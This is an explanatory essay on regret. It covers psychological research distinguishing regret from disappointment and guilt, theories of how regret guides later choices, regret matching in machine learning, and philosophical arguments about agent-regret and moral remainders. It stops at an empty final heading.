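# Regret as a learning signal and as a record of harm

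## What a report of regret can mean

Regret is the painful feeling that things would be better if one had chosen differently. In 1984, Shimanoff counted the emotions that people named in everyday language and found that only love came up more often than regret. However, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008) point out in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt* that this count grouped regret with guilt and remorse.

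Psychologists have mostly studied regret as something useful, because on the usual view its pain guides the next choice. Philosophers have been at least as interested in regret when there is no later choice to guide. A person who says "I regret it" may therefore mean "I would now choose differently", "I have lost something", or both. Anyone who uses the statement to judge a decision, or the adviser behind it, has to work out what the person means.

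Reported regret is what a person says or rates when asked, and it can differ from what the person feels. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, observes that people can truthfully answer yes to "do you regret it?" because they judge the thing regrettable, while feeling nothing. A personnel officer who "regrets to inform" an applicant that someone else got the job may feel no regret and may not even think the decision regrettable.

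### Regret, disappointment and guilt

*Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) sets out the definition of regret that most psychologists accept, then disputes it. Under that definition, a person compares the present situation with the one a different decision would have brought, and blames himself or herself for the difference. The comparison needs a foregone option, meaning an alternative that the person could have chosen and did not. Imagining that the alternative would have been better is enough, so a person can regret turning down a job without ever learning what it was like.

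*Once bitten, twice shy*, a paper on regret and repeated choices, distinguishes regret from disappointment by what the result is compared with. Regret compares it with what another choice would have brought, while disappointment compares it with a better result of the same choice. A family that books a week at the seaside and gets rain is disappointed when it thinks "if only the sun had shone", and regretful when it thinks "if only we had gone to the mountains". Experimenters use gambles to separate the two. In the design that *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment* describes, a participant picks one of two lotteries. If the participant then sees only what the chosen lottery could have paid, an unfavourable comparison produces disappointment. If the participant also sees what the other lottery paid, an unfavourable comparison with that payment can also produce regret.

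Both of the family's thoughts are upward counterfactuals, thoughts about how a past event could have gone better. A downward counterfactual is a thought about how it could have gone worse ("at least the road flooded after we had got through"), and it often, but not always, brings relief. Regret in the standard sense needs an upward counterfactual about one's own choice, not one about the weather. This is experienced regret, which comes after a decision. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* notes that people also weigh anticipated regret, the regret they expect to feel, before they decide.

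Guilt is harder to separate from regret, since both usually arise when people feel responsible for something that went badly. People seem to use "regret" for harm to themselves or to others, and "guilt" mainly for harm to others. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor at night. Half read that they tripped over the shoes and broke a foot, and the other half read that their mother did. Guilt was 5.3 out of 10 when the reader was hurt and 7.8 when the mother was. Regret was 6.3 and 7.2, a difference that chance could explain. In a second scenario, a bicycle was stolen because the reader had left it unlocked. People wanted to kick themselves about equally whether the bicycle was their own or their mother's, but the wish to apologise more than doubled when it was hers.

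Remorse is close to guilt. The philosopher Taylor held that a person can feel regret, but not remorse, about an event they did not help to cause. *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead, 1998) quotes Taylor in order to disagree. Few would object to the claim about remorse, but psychologists have argued for almost thirty years about whether people can regret events they had no part in causing.

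### Regret without responsibility

If regret involves self-blame, people should not feel it about things they did not choose. *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes* (Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan, 1997) reported five experiments that cast doubt on this. Readers gave the same ratings to imaginary students who ended up in the same mediocre section of a course, whether by their own decision or because a computer had moved them.

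Zeelenberg and colleagues objected that most of those ratings measured how happy each student would be, and none directly measured how strong the regret was. They ran the scenario again with 60 Dutch undergraduates and added the missing questions. For Alan, who leaves a section that turns out to have been terrific, rated happiness did not depend on who had made the switch, but rated regret did. Regret averaged 7.23 on a scale from 1 to 9 when he had chosen to move and 3.53 when the computer had moved him. Disappointment went the other way, averaging 6.10 when he had chosen and 7.43 when the computer had.

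That is good evidence that choosing for oneself makes regret stronger, but weaker evidence that regret requires choice. Readers rated Alan's regret at 3.53 even when he had decided nothing, on a scale that started at 1 for "no regret". They gave 2.10 to a student whom the computer had moved out of a dreadful section, so they were not simply avoiding the bottom of the scale.

Matarazzo and colleagues ran two experiments in Italy, each with 336 working adults. In one, a company executive stays at home instead of running a new branch abroad. Some participants read that the executive preferred to stay, others that an accident had made going impossible. When staying turned out well, with a promotion and a small pay rise, participants rated the regret of the executive who preferred to stay at 4.8 out of 9 a few days later. They rated the regret of the executive who had the accident at 7.2, although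 they held that executive much less responsible. When staying turned out badly, they rated the two executives' regret about the same. The second experiment, about giving up a basketball career, had similar results.

However, participants were rating a character in a story, and because the accident was itself a misfortune, they may have been rating sorrow about the injury as well as about the lost post. The questionnaire used the Italian word *rimpianto*, one of two that translate "regret", and the other, *rammarico*, might have produced different ratings.

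People describing their own lives also report regret about events they did not choose. Feeney, McNair and Andelic (2025), in *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts*, analysed answers that 260 clients of a UK debt resolution company had given in 2012 about the run-up to their money troubles. The clients listed 601 regrets, and 36% of the clients named at least one that the coders classed as an event outside the person's control, such as losing a job through ill health. The coders applied this class broadly, and included someone who had ignored a health problem and then delayed treatment. *Life satisfaction, regret, and death reflection among older adults in Turkey* reports interviews in which several people regretted that family pressure or early marriage had cut short their schooling. "I never wanted to drop out," one man said. The interviewers had asked about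 things people wished they had not done or experienced, so answers could include events that nobody chose.

Richardson would broaden the definition to fit such cases. She defines regret as the discomfort of finding that things are, or will be, worse than they could have been, measured against something one values. On this definition, people often regret mistakes and choices, but regret requires neither, and a person can feel it together with disappointment or shame about the same event. Psychologists who study decisions have reason to keep the narrower definition, because it picks out cases in which the person could have chosen differently. But people who fill in a questionnaire have not agreed to either definition, so a high rating does not establish that the person had a choice, let alone made a bad one.

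### Good decisions that end badly

Even when a person's choice led to the loss, the decision may have been a good one. Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the person could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome. For example, suppose a £10 bet has a 9 in 10 chance of returning £50. The average return is 0.9 × £50 = £45, so the buyer gains £35 on average. If the chance is only 1 in 10, the average return is £5 and the buyer loses £5 on average. For someone who can afford to lose £10 and cares only about the money, the first bet is a good decision and the second a bad one, even though either can win or lose.

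| | The bet wins | The bet loses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 chance of £50 | Good decision, good outcome | Good decision, bad outcome |
| 1 in 10 chance of £50 | Bad decision, good outcome | Bad decision, bad outcome |

Someone who loses the good bet can correctly think "if only I had kept my £10", while someone who wins the bad bet has no reason to think this and may well make another like it. So regret is likely after one of the good decisions in the table and unlikely after one of the bad ones.

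Decision justification theory, which Matarazzo and colleagues review, traces regret to two sources that need not occur together. These are an outcome worse than the alternative and the awareness of having decided rashly or without good reason. Self-blame belongs to the second. If the theory is right, people who chose carefully should regret a bad result less, and several earlier studies found that they do. In the Italian experiments, however, ratings of how justified the decision was did not predict regret. They did predict how angry the character would be with himself or herself and, in the first experiment, how satisfied the character would be. Until that conflict is explained, the strength of someone's regret is a poor guide to how well the person decided.

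### Three people who answer 7

Three people might each rate their regret at 7 out of 10. One sent her sister a cruel message and can still apologise. Another chose the treatment best supported by the evidence and lost the hearing in one ear. The third kept putting off a visit to his father, and then his father died.

The woman decided badly and could have known it as she typed. The patient decided well. It is hard to judge the son's decision without knowing what he had heard about his father's health, because people ordinarily put off visiting a fit man of sixty but not a dying one. The woman may be able to mend what she damaged, but the patient's hearing loss is permanent and the son's father is dead.

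The feelings behind the number probably differ as well. Hers probably include a good deal of guilt, since someone else was hurt. The patient may be thinking "if only I had taken the other treatment", which is regret, or "if only this one had gone as it usually does", which is disappointment, and can easily report either one when asked about regret.

People can rate two regrets as equally strong but experience them differently. Kedia and Hilton (2011), in *Hot as hell! The self-conscious nature of action regrets*, asked 149 students in Toulouse to recall their biggest regret about something they had done and their biggest about something they had failed to do. The students rated the two as almost equally strong, at 5.00 and 5.09 on a seven-point scale. But they reported more guilt about what they had done (5.14 against 4.01), felt more responsible for it, and were more inclined to think they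 had broken a moral rule. They felt more frustration about what they had failed to do. The woman and the son could differ in the same way, and a form that asked only how strong their regret was would not record that difference.

In some groups, ratings of regret intensity barely vary. Of the regrets that Feeney and colleagues collected from people in debt, 82% received the top score of 5, and the researchers gave up on analysing intensity. What people wrote about their regrets was far more informative. *The relationship between life regrets and well-being*, a systematic review, lists other studies that also measured whether people could still undo the consequences, how much control they felt they had, and whether they had come to terms with what happened.

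A report of regret can therefore be read as a signal for correction, meaning that the person, or whoever advised them, should do something differently. It can also be read as a record of harm, meaning that the person has lost something of value, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Both readings can be true at once, as they are for the woman and her sister.

The choice of reading matters when a developer uses regret to judge whether an AI assistant helped. Suppose the developer asks users, some weeks after a conversation, how much they regret what they did, and counts a low answer as a success. If the assistant had helped to sharpen the message to the sister, the woman's 7 should count against it. If it had laid out the evidence on the treatments fairly, the patient's 7 should not, and a developer who changed the assistant in response would be training it to give worse medical information.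 The patient's answer is still useful because it records that a person lost the hearing in one ear. That person may need help now, and the next patient should be told about the risk. To interpret the son's answer, the developer would have to check the conversation for whether he had asked if the visit could wait, what he had said about his father's health, and what the assistant had told him.

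## How regret is supposed to improve later decisions

Psychologists who think that the pain of regret guides the next choice disagree about how. One theory explains this by the "if only" thought, another by people's dislike of the feeling, and another by self-blame. Economists and computer scientists have a separate version, in which regret is a number rather than a feeling.

### From a missed goal to a new plan

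According to the functional theory of counterfactual thinking, thoughts about how a past event could have gone differently serve mainly to prepare people for the next attempt at a goal. Neal Roese set out the basis of the theory in 1994 and developed it with Kai Epstude in 2008. Roese and Epstude (2017) updated it in *The functional theory of counterfactual thinking*.

The process has four steps. For example, a student misses a goal by failing an exam. The failure prompts an upward counterfactual: "If only I had studied more, I would have passed." This thought leads the student to intend to study more, and the student then does so for the next exam.

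The process begins with a goal because, as Epstude and Roese (2008) argue, most "if only" thoughts in daily life are about getting something the person wants. Roese and Morrison (2009) write in *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking* that such thoughts come more often after failure than after success. Success tends to prompt the opposite kind of thought. *For Better and For Worse*, a study of frequent gamblers, gives the example of a student who scrapes through and thinks "at least I studied a bit". So the process would do little to help someone who wins a bad bet.

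The "if only" thought is useful because it identifies a cause. Roese and Morrison give the example of Ellen, who is in financial trouble after a fire and thinks that buying insurance would have prevented the trouble. The world she imagines matches the real one except for her decision, so her decision must account for the difference in outcome. John Stuart Mill called this way of finding causes the method of difference.

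However, psychologists now assume that a counterfactual highlights a cause the person already found plausible, so Ellen did not discover the cause through hers. If a student failed because he revised the wrong chapters, but believes he studied too little, he will spend more hours on the wrong chapters.

People can also pick something out as the cause because they can easily imagine it going differently. Roese and Morrison describe Harry, who is attacked late at night near his flat. People can easily picture Harry taking another route, and those who do tend to blame him more, although the attacker is plainly at fault. If Harry thinks the same way, he will regret taking an ordinary walk.

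The pain of regret comes from comparing the actual result with a better imagined one, whether or not the person finds a cause. Winning $50 is less pleasant for someone who nearly won $100. Roese and Morrison cite a study in which Olympic silver medallists were less satisfied than bronze medallists, because the silver medallists thought about nearly winning and the bronze medallists about nearly getting no medal. A regret therefore hurts more when the imagined result was much better, even if the person has not found the right cause and so learns nothing useful from it.

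### The content-specific and content-neutral pathways

In the content-specific pathway, one of two that Roese and Epstude describe, a counterfactual changes behaviour by supplying a plan. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* gives the example of a person who gets wet, thinks "I could have avoided this if I had remembered an umbrella", and brings one next time. The review also describes an experiment on the link between such thoughts and intentions, in which participants read about a mishap, such as spilt milk. Those who then read "I could have been more careful" were quicker to judge the statement "In the future I will be more careful" than those who had instead judged how often such mishaps happened to them. This difference in speed does not show that people are more careful afterwards.

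In the content-neutral pathway, the bad feeling raises effort or attention regardless of what the thought was about. Suppose the person got wet on the way to a job interview. Before the next one, he checks the train times and prints a spare copy of his CV, although neither would have kept him dry. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* adds that this pathway may make people consider more alternatives, and describes the content-specific pathway as well supported.

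The two pathways should respond differently to comfort and to mistaken thoughts. If a friend cheers the man up, his plan to carry an umbrella should last because it depends on what he thought, while his extra care should fade because it depends on how bad he feels. If he blames the wet suit on having left his lucky tie at home, he learns a superstition through the content-specific pathway, but he may still arrive on time for the next interview because of the content-neutral one.

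Roese and Epstude acknowledge two challenges to the theory. One is that counterfactuals may not usually take a form that helps people pursue goals. "If only I had left earlier" describes something a person can do tomorrow, but "if only it had not rained" does not. If most everyday counterfactuals resemble the one about rain, the content-specific pathway can seldom guide later behavior.

The other challenge is that regret's effects on behaviour may be mainly harmful. Roese and Morrison describe an investor who switches after seeing that a different investment would have left her 25% better off. Investors already tend to switch too often, paying transaction costs each time, and regret makes the tendency worse. People who keep going over past failings also risk depression and anxiety. Roese and Epstude still conclude that counterfactual thoughts about particular events are generally beneficial,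 though this leaves room for many regrets that make the next decision worse.

### Regret as something people manage

Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, start from the fact that regret is unpleasant. People try to avoid it before a decision and to reduce it afterwards. Like Roese and Epstude, they think that emotions exist to guide behaviour, and they sum this up as "feeling is for doing". They propose that people manage regret in order to get better results now and to learn how to get better results later. They list fourteen strategies:

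| Focus | Before the outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Decide more carefully; choose something easy to justify; let someone else decide; delay or avoid deciding | Undo the decision; justify it; deny responsibility for it |
| The alternatives | Keep the choice reversible; avoid finding out how the other option did | Switch to the alternative; reappraise the alternative |
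| The feeling | Brace for regret | Look for a silver lining; suppress or deny the regret |

Only some of these are likely to improve a later decision. Deciding more carefully should help, and so should switching when the alternative really is better. Someone who hands the decision to an investment adviser may feel less regret because the adviser is responsible for the choice, without learning anything about investing.

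Avoiding news of the other option is worse, because it removes the information a person would need to learn from the choice. Zeelenberg and Pieters describe experiments in which people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one. When people expected to learn the result of one gamble whatever they chose, they tended to choose that gamble, whether it was the safe one or the risky one. They thereby avoided finding out that they had passed up something better.

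Zeelenberg and Pieters admit they know "next to nothing" about how well the strategies for preventing regret work. Some may backfire. For example, people prefer decisions they can reverse, but one study found they were more satisfied with irreversible ones. *Measuring Experienced and Anticipated Regret Regulation* has since introduced a questionnaire on how much people tend to prevent and manage regret, but people may habitually use a strategy that does not work.

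Roese, Summerville and Fessel (2007), in *Regret and Behavior*, accept most of the theory but think it is wrong to treat avoiding regret as the final goal. They argue that shoppers want to avoid regret mainly because they want to avoid bad products, and that "people regulate regret in order to regulate behavior." Of the responses to a bad outcome that Zeelenberg and Pieters list, they count only undoing or reversing the decision as behaviour. The others change how the person sees what happened.

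They also propose an opportunity principle, which is that regret is more intense when the person can still do something about the problem. When people can do nothing about it, they reinterpret what happened and their regret weakens. If so, strong regret would be a sign that action is possible.

Zeelenberg and Pieters replied with the example of a heating system. The thermostat setting represents the goal, the signal that the room is too cold represents the emotion, and the furnace switching on and off represents the behaviour. When someone opens a window, the furnace runs longer and the room stays at about the same temperature. An observer who knows the setting can predict the temperature but not when the furnace will run. They argue that people likewise use emotions as information about their goals and adjust their behaviour as needed.

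However, people can also reduce regret by lowering their standards, a strategy Zeelenberg and Pieters added to their list in the same reply. An investor who earned 6% when the other option would have earned 10% can decide to be satisfied with 6%. That may be sensible, especially if the 10% was luck, but it lets regret fall without any improvement in the person's decisions or results.

In *Regret Regulation*, another comment on the theory, Inman (2007) argues that people should learn to separate the self-reproach in regret from the lesson. He asked 93 business students to imagine a spring break in either Colorado or Florida, and told them how both places had turned out. Students were less satisfied when the place they had not chosen turned out well (64.5 out of 100, against 80.3 when it turned out badly). They also expected less enjoyment in future from the place they had chosen (68.2 against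 76.6), even though good weather in one place is no evidence about the other.

Zeelenberg and Pieters object that Inman never measured regret, so the students may have rated their choice lower without feeling any. But even if the students felt no regret, they drew a conclusion about one option from information about the other.

### A poor outcome and an unjustified choice

*Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) introduced decision justification theory, which traces regret to a poor outcome, to self-blame for a poor choice, or to both. *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2005) further distinguishes between regret about the outcome, the option chosen, and the process of choosing. A patient can regret that her cancer came back without regretting her decision to forgo further treatment. She can also regret having decided in a hurry while still thinking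 she picked the right treatment. A driver who gets home safely after drinking too much has no bad outcome to regret, but may be ashamed the next morning of having decided to drive. Connolly and Reb doubt that many drivers are so self-critical, since people mostly question their choices after something goes wrong.

The theory helped to explain why people sometimes expect action to cause more regret than inaction, and sometimes the reverse. In a well-known 1982 study, most people thought that an investor who lost money by buying a share would feel more regret than one who lost the same amount by keeping one. Later researchers asked about a football coach whose team loses after he has either changed the line-up or left it alone. People expected more regret from the coach who made changes if the team had been winning, but more from the coach who did nothing if it had been losing. The regret they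 expected depended on whether the coach had a good reason for his choice.

If decision justification theory is right, any lesson from regret comes from the self-blame in it. A person who regrets only the outcome has found no fault with the decision and so has no reason to decide differently next time. Connolly and Reb therefore recommend measuring outcome regret and self-blame separately. Support for the theory is mixed, though, as the Italian experiments by Matarazzo and colleagues showed.

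Another problem is that a choice can be easy to justify without being good. Connolly and Reb describe a study in which students led to think about regret were more likely to choose a well-known brand over a cheaper, unfamiliar one. Zeelenberg and Pieters quote an older argument that an investor who loses money on shares in IBM, then the conventional choice, can treat the loss as an act of God, while one who loses money on an obscure company blames himself. Someone who learns from self-blame may therefore learn to make choices that are easy to defend, whether or not they are better.

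### Calculated regret

In mathematics and machine learning, regret is the gap between the payoff received and the payoff of the best alternative. No feeling is implied, so "calculated regret" is a clearer name. A commuter's choice between two roads shows how it works. Route B always takes 30 minutes. Route A takes 20 minutes on a clear day and 50 when there is a jam. The commuter has taken route A for four days:

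| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes by route A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| Minutes by route B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Regret for not taking B | −10 | −10 | −10 | 20 | −10 |

A negative number means A was faster. On the morning of day 5, the previous day's regret of 20 minutes favors switching to B, but the total regret over the four days is minus 10 minutes, which favors staying with A.

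The oldest rule based on calculated regret is minimax regret, which Zeelenberg and Pieters describe. The commuter finds the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option with the smallest. The largest possible regret is 20 minutes for A, on a day with a jam, and 10 minutes for B, on a clear day. The commuter therefore picks B, and would do so even if A jammed only once a year. Critics object that the rule ignores how likely each outcome is.

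A learning rule takes account of how often things happen. One common rule keeps an estimate of how long each route takes and moves it part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (new result − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the latest result changes the estimate. Suppose the estimate for A is 20 minutes after three clear days, and the jam on day 4 raises it to 20 + 30α. The commuter switches to B if α is above one third. For example, an α of 0.2 gives a new estimate of 26 minutes, so the commuter stays with A, while an α of 0.5 gives 35 minutes, so the commuter switches.

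Suppose α is 0.5, the commuter takes B on day 5, and A is clear again. If the commuter learns only from the route taken, the estimate for A stays at 35 minutes, and the commuter keeps taking B forever, even if A never jams again. Counterfactual updating avoids this by applying the same rule to the option not chosen. A commuter who hears on the radio that A took 20 minutes lowers the estimate for A to 35 + 0.5 × (20 − 35) = 27.5 minutes and goes back to A on day 6.

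The rule uses information about road A to revise only the estimate for A, whereas Inman's students rated one holiday lower because the other went well. The rule also needs an actual result, but people often have to imagine how the option they rejected would have turned out. A commuter stuck on A may imagine that B is clear when the same accident has blocked both roads.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proposed a rule called regret matching in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. For each option, the player adds up regret, which is how much better that option would have done than the player's actual choices. In the simplest version, the player then chooses at random among the options with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If the totals for three routes are 10, 30 and −5 minutes, the player takes them with probabilities of 1/4, 3/4 and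 0.

The commuter's total for B is −10. The simplest version leaves the choice open when no total is positive. Hart and Mas-Colell's main version starts from the option last played and moves only to options with positive regret, so the commuter stays on A. If there is another jam on day 5, the total for B rises to +10 and the simplest version switches to B. By then A has averaged 32 minutes, so B has been the better route.

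Regret matching comes with a guarantee, and with two routes the proof is short. Suppose both totals are positive; call them R(A) and R(B), and call their sum S. Suppose A turns out to be d minutes faster today. The player takes B with probability R(B)/S, which adds d to R(A). The player takes A with probability R(A)/S, which subtracts d from R(B). If each expected change is multiplied by the total it changes, the two cancel:

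R(A) × d × R(B)/S − R(B) × d × R(A)/S = 0

Because they cancel, the sum of the squared positive totals grows on average by no more than d² a day. If the routes never differ by more than 20 minutes, that is at most 400 a day, so expected regret after n days is at most √(400n) = 20√n minutes. This averages at most 2 minutes a day over 100 days and 0.2 minutes a day over 10,000. In the long run the player does about as well as someone who knew from the start which single route would be better overall. The guarantee depends on adding up every day, including days when the player had nothing to regret.

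### One regret is one sample

Yesterday's regret is one observation of how the two routes compare, and an unrepresentative one, because the commuter feels regret only on days when route A does badly. The three clear days count just as much in the sum, but the commuter had no "if only" thought to remember them by.

Four days is also a small sample. If A jams on one day in ten, the chance of exactly one jam in four days is 29%. If it jams on four days in ten, which would make B faster on average, the chance is 35%. The commuter's record fits both rates about equally well, so the total of −10 is a weak reason to stay with A, though still a better guide than the 20 minutes alone.

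The latest result should count for more when conditions persist. If jams happen at random on one day in four, A will take 27.5 minutes on average tomorrow, and switching to B would add 2.5 minutes. If roadworks have started, and a jam today means a 60% chance of another tomorrow, A will take 38 minutes on average and the commuter should switch. The regret over today's jam is the same size in both cases, so to choose well the commuter has to know why the jam happened.

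An "if only" thought can suggest a policy that was not among the original options. "If only I had checked the traffic" leads to a better policy than "if only I had taken B," which only leads to a switch. A commuter who checked each morning, and took B only when A had a jam, would have spent 20, 20, 20 and 30 minutes on the road, averaging 22.5 minutes, less than if they had always taken either route. Regret matching would find this policy only if someone had put it on the list of options.

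### What could prove the theories wrong

The functional theory would be hard to defend if most everyday "if only" thoughts were about things people cannot control or will never face again, or if people who had such thoughts improved no more than people who had none. To show that the content of the thought matters, researchers would need a comparison group who felt equally bad but had a different thought, or none. To show that the bad feeling alone leads to improvement, they would need to find improvement on tasks unrelated to the thought.

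Researchers have to measure whether regret improves later choices, not only whether it changes them. If they counted all choice switching (choosing a different option when the same choice comes again) as learning, they would count a commuter who abandons a route after one traffic jam as a success, even if that route is usually faster. Testing the theory therefore requires experiments in which the researcher knows which option is better.

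Regret regulation theory depends on regret having effects that other bad feelings do not. In a study of dissatisfied customers, Zeelenberg and Pieters found that regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining and telling others. In a later customer survey, the same researchers found that regret still mattered after they controlled for general negative feeling. This supports treating regret as a separate signal, which there would be little reason to do if a general rating of displeasure predicted switching just as well.

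According to the opportunity principle, regret should weaken when nothing can be done. The son who put off visiting his father cannot visit him now, so his regret should weaken as he reinterprets what happened. If it is just as strong ten years later, that counts against the principle. Roese and colleagues could reply that he still has a mother to visit. But almost everyone has some later choice that a regret might improve, and if any such choice counts as an opportunity, no lasting regret could count against the principle. To test it fairly, researchers have to specify in advance which later decision the regret should improve.

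## Why regret can be fitting when nothing can be learned

On the functional theory, regret is worth its pain because it improves later choices. Many philosophers think regret can also be fitting when it improves nothing. An emotion is fitting when the person who feels it is right about its object. Fear of a bear is fitting if the bear is dangerous, even if the fear makes the person freeze and does more harm than good. Similarly, regret might be fitting because something of value is gone, even if the person can't use the lesson.

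### The lorry driver

In the best-known example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck*, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the driver was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darted out in front of him.

Williams says that regret in general involves a thought like "how much better if it had been otherwise". Anyone who knows about the death can think this, including a passenger in the cab. The driver can also think that he might have acted otherwise. Williams calls this agent-regret, and people can feel it only about their own actions or actions they took part in. It covers deliberate acts as well as accidents.

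Other people will tell the driver that it was not his fault, and Williams thinks they are right to comfort him. But they would have some doubt about a driver who accepted the comfort too readily. The driver may also want to make some kind of restitution to the child's family. He might offer money without feeling agent-regret, though, only because he thinks it unfair for the family to bear the cost.

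The functional theory offers little justification for the driver's regret. "If only I had set off five minutes later" is true, but it gives him no reason to set off later tomorrow, because he would be just as likely to meet a child in the road then.

Many people would find a driver's calm after a child's death disturbing even if a camera in the cab showed that he drove perfectly. People who shrug off a death may tend to be careless, so observers could take his calm as evidence about how he drives, but that would not explain their reaction once they had seen the footage. They would apparently still be disturbed because the death seems to matter too little to him. Williams does not claim that this proves the regret rational. He claims that there is no ground for condemning such feelings as irrational, and that people could not give them up without changing much of how they see themselves. Critics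 would therefore have to explain what mistake a driver makes by feeling regret.

If the driver's regret is fitting, other people need a way to take it seriously without treating him as guilty. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues for responses that do not blame him, and considers tort law and restorative justice as possible starting points. Restorative justice brings together people who caused harm and people who suffered it.

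### What a right choice leaves undone

In an earlier essay, *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams wrote about people who cannot do everything they ought to do. Philosophers call what is left over after such a person has chosen rightly a moral remainder. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. Her situation seems to lead to a contradiction:

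1. Mary ought to go to the airport.
2. Mary ought to go to the gym.
3. She cannot do both.
4. From 1 and 2, she ought to do both.
5. From 3, it is not the case that she ought to do both, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

Williams rejects the step to line 4, which logicians call agglomeration. On his view, Mary ought to do each thing, but it does not follow that she ought to do both. So when she goes to the airport, she still fails to do something she ought to have done. An easier response is to say that Mary only ever had one real duty, the weightier one, but then she has nothing to regret once she has done it.

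Beirlaen thinks Williams was right about the conflict but gave up too much logic. Suppose Smith's country requires him to fight or to do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He clearly ought to do alternative service, but we can reach that conclusion only by joining his two duties. Beirlaen therefore keeps agglomeration for duties that a person can fulfil together and drops it for those that conflict. On this version, Mary still has both of her duties.

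Mary can at least learn to keep a diary, but Agamemnon, Williams's own example, has not even a small lesson like that to learn. A goddess is holding up his expedition against Troy, and a seer tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter to appease the goddess. He has a duty as a commander to further the expedition and a duty as a father not to kill his daughter, so he will fail in one of them whatever he does, even though he did not create the conflict by careless planning.

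However, Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. People often ignore defeated reasons without regret. A traveller who pays extra for a direct train had a reason to take the cheaper one, but doesn't regret the choice on arriving early. Mary's case seems different because her friend is standing outside the gym and can fairly complain. If that is the missing step, a remainder exists because Mary has let someone down, and there may be no remainder when the defeated reason mattered to nobody else.

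### Regret over a lesser good

People also give up good things when no duty is involved. On a common view, regretting this is rational only if the thing given up was of a different kind from the thing gained. Someone who chooses a lecture over a dance gains knowledge but misses a pleasure the lecture did not offer. Taking £10 instead of £5 leaves nothing to regret, because the £10 can buy everything the £5 would have bought and more.

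Philosophers use this view to argue about how many fundamental kinds of value there are. Monists hold that there is only one, such as pleasure, and pluralists hold that there are several. If regret over a good choice is rational and requires goods of different kinds, monism is false. Blum, in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (2023), notes that pluralists commonly claim an advantage over monists on this point.

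Hurka (1996) argued in *Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret* that pluralists have no advantage over monists, who recognize only one kind of good, in explaining rational regret. He agrees that the best choice can leave something worth regretting, but he thinks the lost good can be of the same kind as the one gained, as long as it is a separate good. Suppose only pleasure has value, and an aunt has one concert ticket to give to either Ana, who would get 10 units of pleasure from the concert, or Ben, who would get 5. The aunt rightly gives the ticket to Ana. Ana's 10 units don't include the 5 that Ben would have had, so even a monist can regret that Ben missed out.

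Hurka also says how much regret is appropriate. On his proportionality view, which McIntyre (1996) sets out in a commentary, people should divide their feelings between goods in proportion to each good's value. The aunt should care half as much about Ben's lost pleasure as about Ana's pleasure. It would be a mistake for her to regret Ben's loss so much that she wished she had given him the ticket.

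A pluralist can ask the monist in what respect it would have been better if Ben had gone. If only pleasure counts, that outcome is worse by 5 units and better in no respect. Perhaps the aunt really regrets that Ben did not get a turn, and fairness is a second kind of value. The monist can reply that it would have been better for Ben, which is a fact about who would have had the pleasure and adds no new kind of good. Hooker (1996) thought Hurka had settled the matter.

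The monist's reply is less convincing when both pleasures would have gone to the same person. If Ana picks the better of two concerts for herself, Hurka's view implies that she should feel some regret about the other, but many people would feel none and would not think they had missed anything. A monist could drop the claim that such regret is rational and say instead that a habit of noticing missed pleasures is useful, but that would again justify regret only by its usefulness.

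### Twice wretched

Spinoza thought the pain of regret was a second misfortune. He wrote in his *Ethics* (1677, Part IV, Proposition 54) that repentance does not arise from reason and that a person who repents is "twice wretched", because they give in first to a bad desire and then to sadness.

Spinoza argued that repentance, like the fear that restrains a crowd, brings people more advantage than harm because they rarely live by reason. But he also held that reason can lead a person to do anything that a passion can, so a fully reasonable person would do what repentance makes other people do, without feeling the sadness.

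According to Briley's summary in *The Normative Justifications of Regret* (2019), the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner argues in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?* (1992) that regret is impractical and unreasonable because it only adds another pain to the first.

This argument is strong because a person can accept it and still put things right. The woman who sent her sister a cruel message can see that it was cruel, apologise, and decide never to write to her sister when she is angry. If she also lies awake hating what she did, she is unhappy too and her sister is no better off. The sister might not believe an apology from someone who seemed untroubled. But if the sister wants her to suffer, and not only to understand what she did and stop doing it, she wants something closer to punishment than to repair.

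The argument is even stronger for the lorry driver, who has no fault to correct. He can visit the child's parents and help with the funeral whether or not he feels terrible. Williams himself says people are right to try to comfort the driver.

Wallace offers a partial answer in *Replies*. He argues that valuing something partly means being disposed to feel anxious when it is in danger, satisfied when it does well, and distressed when someone damages or destroys it. If so, a person cannot simply stop feeling the pain and go on caring. If someone felt nothing when a friend died, we would have reason to doubt that he had cared about the friend.

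However, this supports sadness about the death more directly than it supports agent-regret. The passenger in the cab can value the child's life as much as the driver does and be just as sad. To defend the driver's extra pain, we have to add that he also values not being the cause of a child's death. Most people value that, and on Wallace's account they will feel distress when they turn out to be the cause.

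Regret can be fitting even when a person would be better off without it. Bittner's argument, as Briley reports it, is mainly about the harm regret does. That harm may be a good reason to help the driver feel less regret, but it does not show that he is wrong about anything, since the child is dead and his lorry killed her.

### Becoming glad of a mistake

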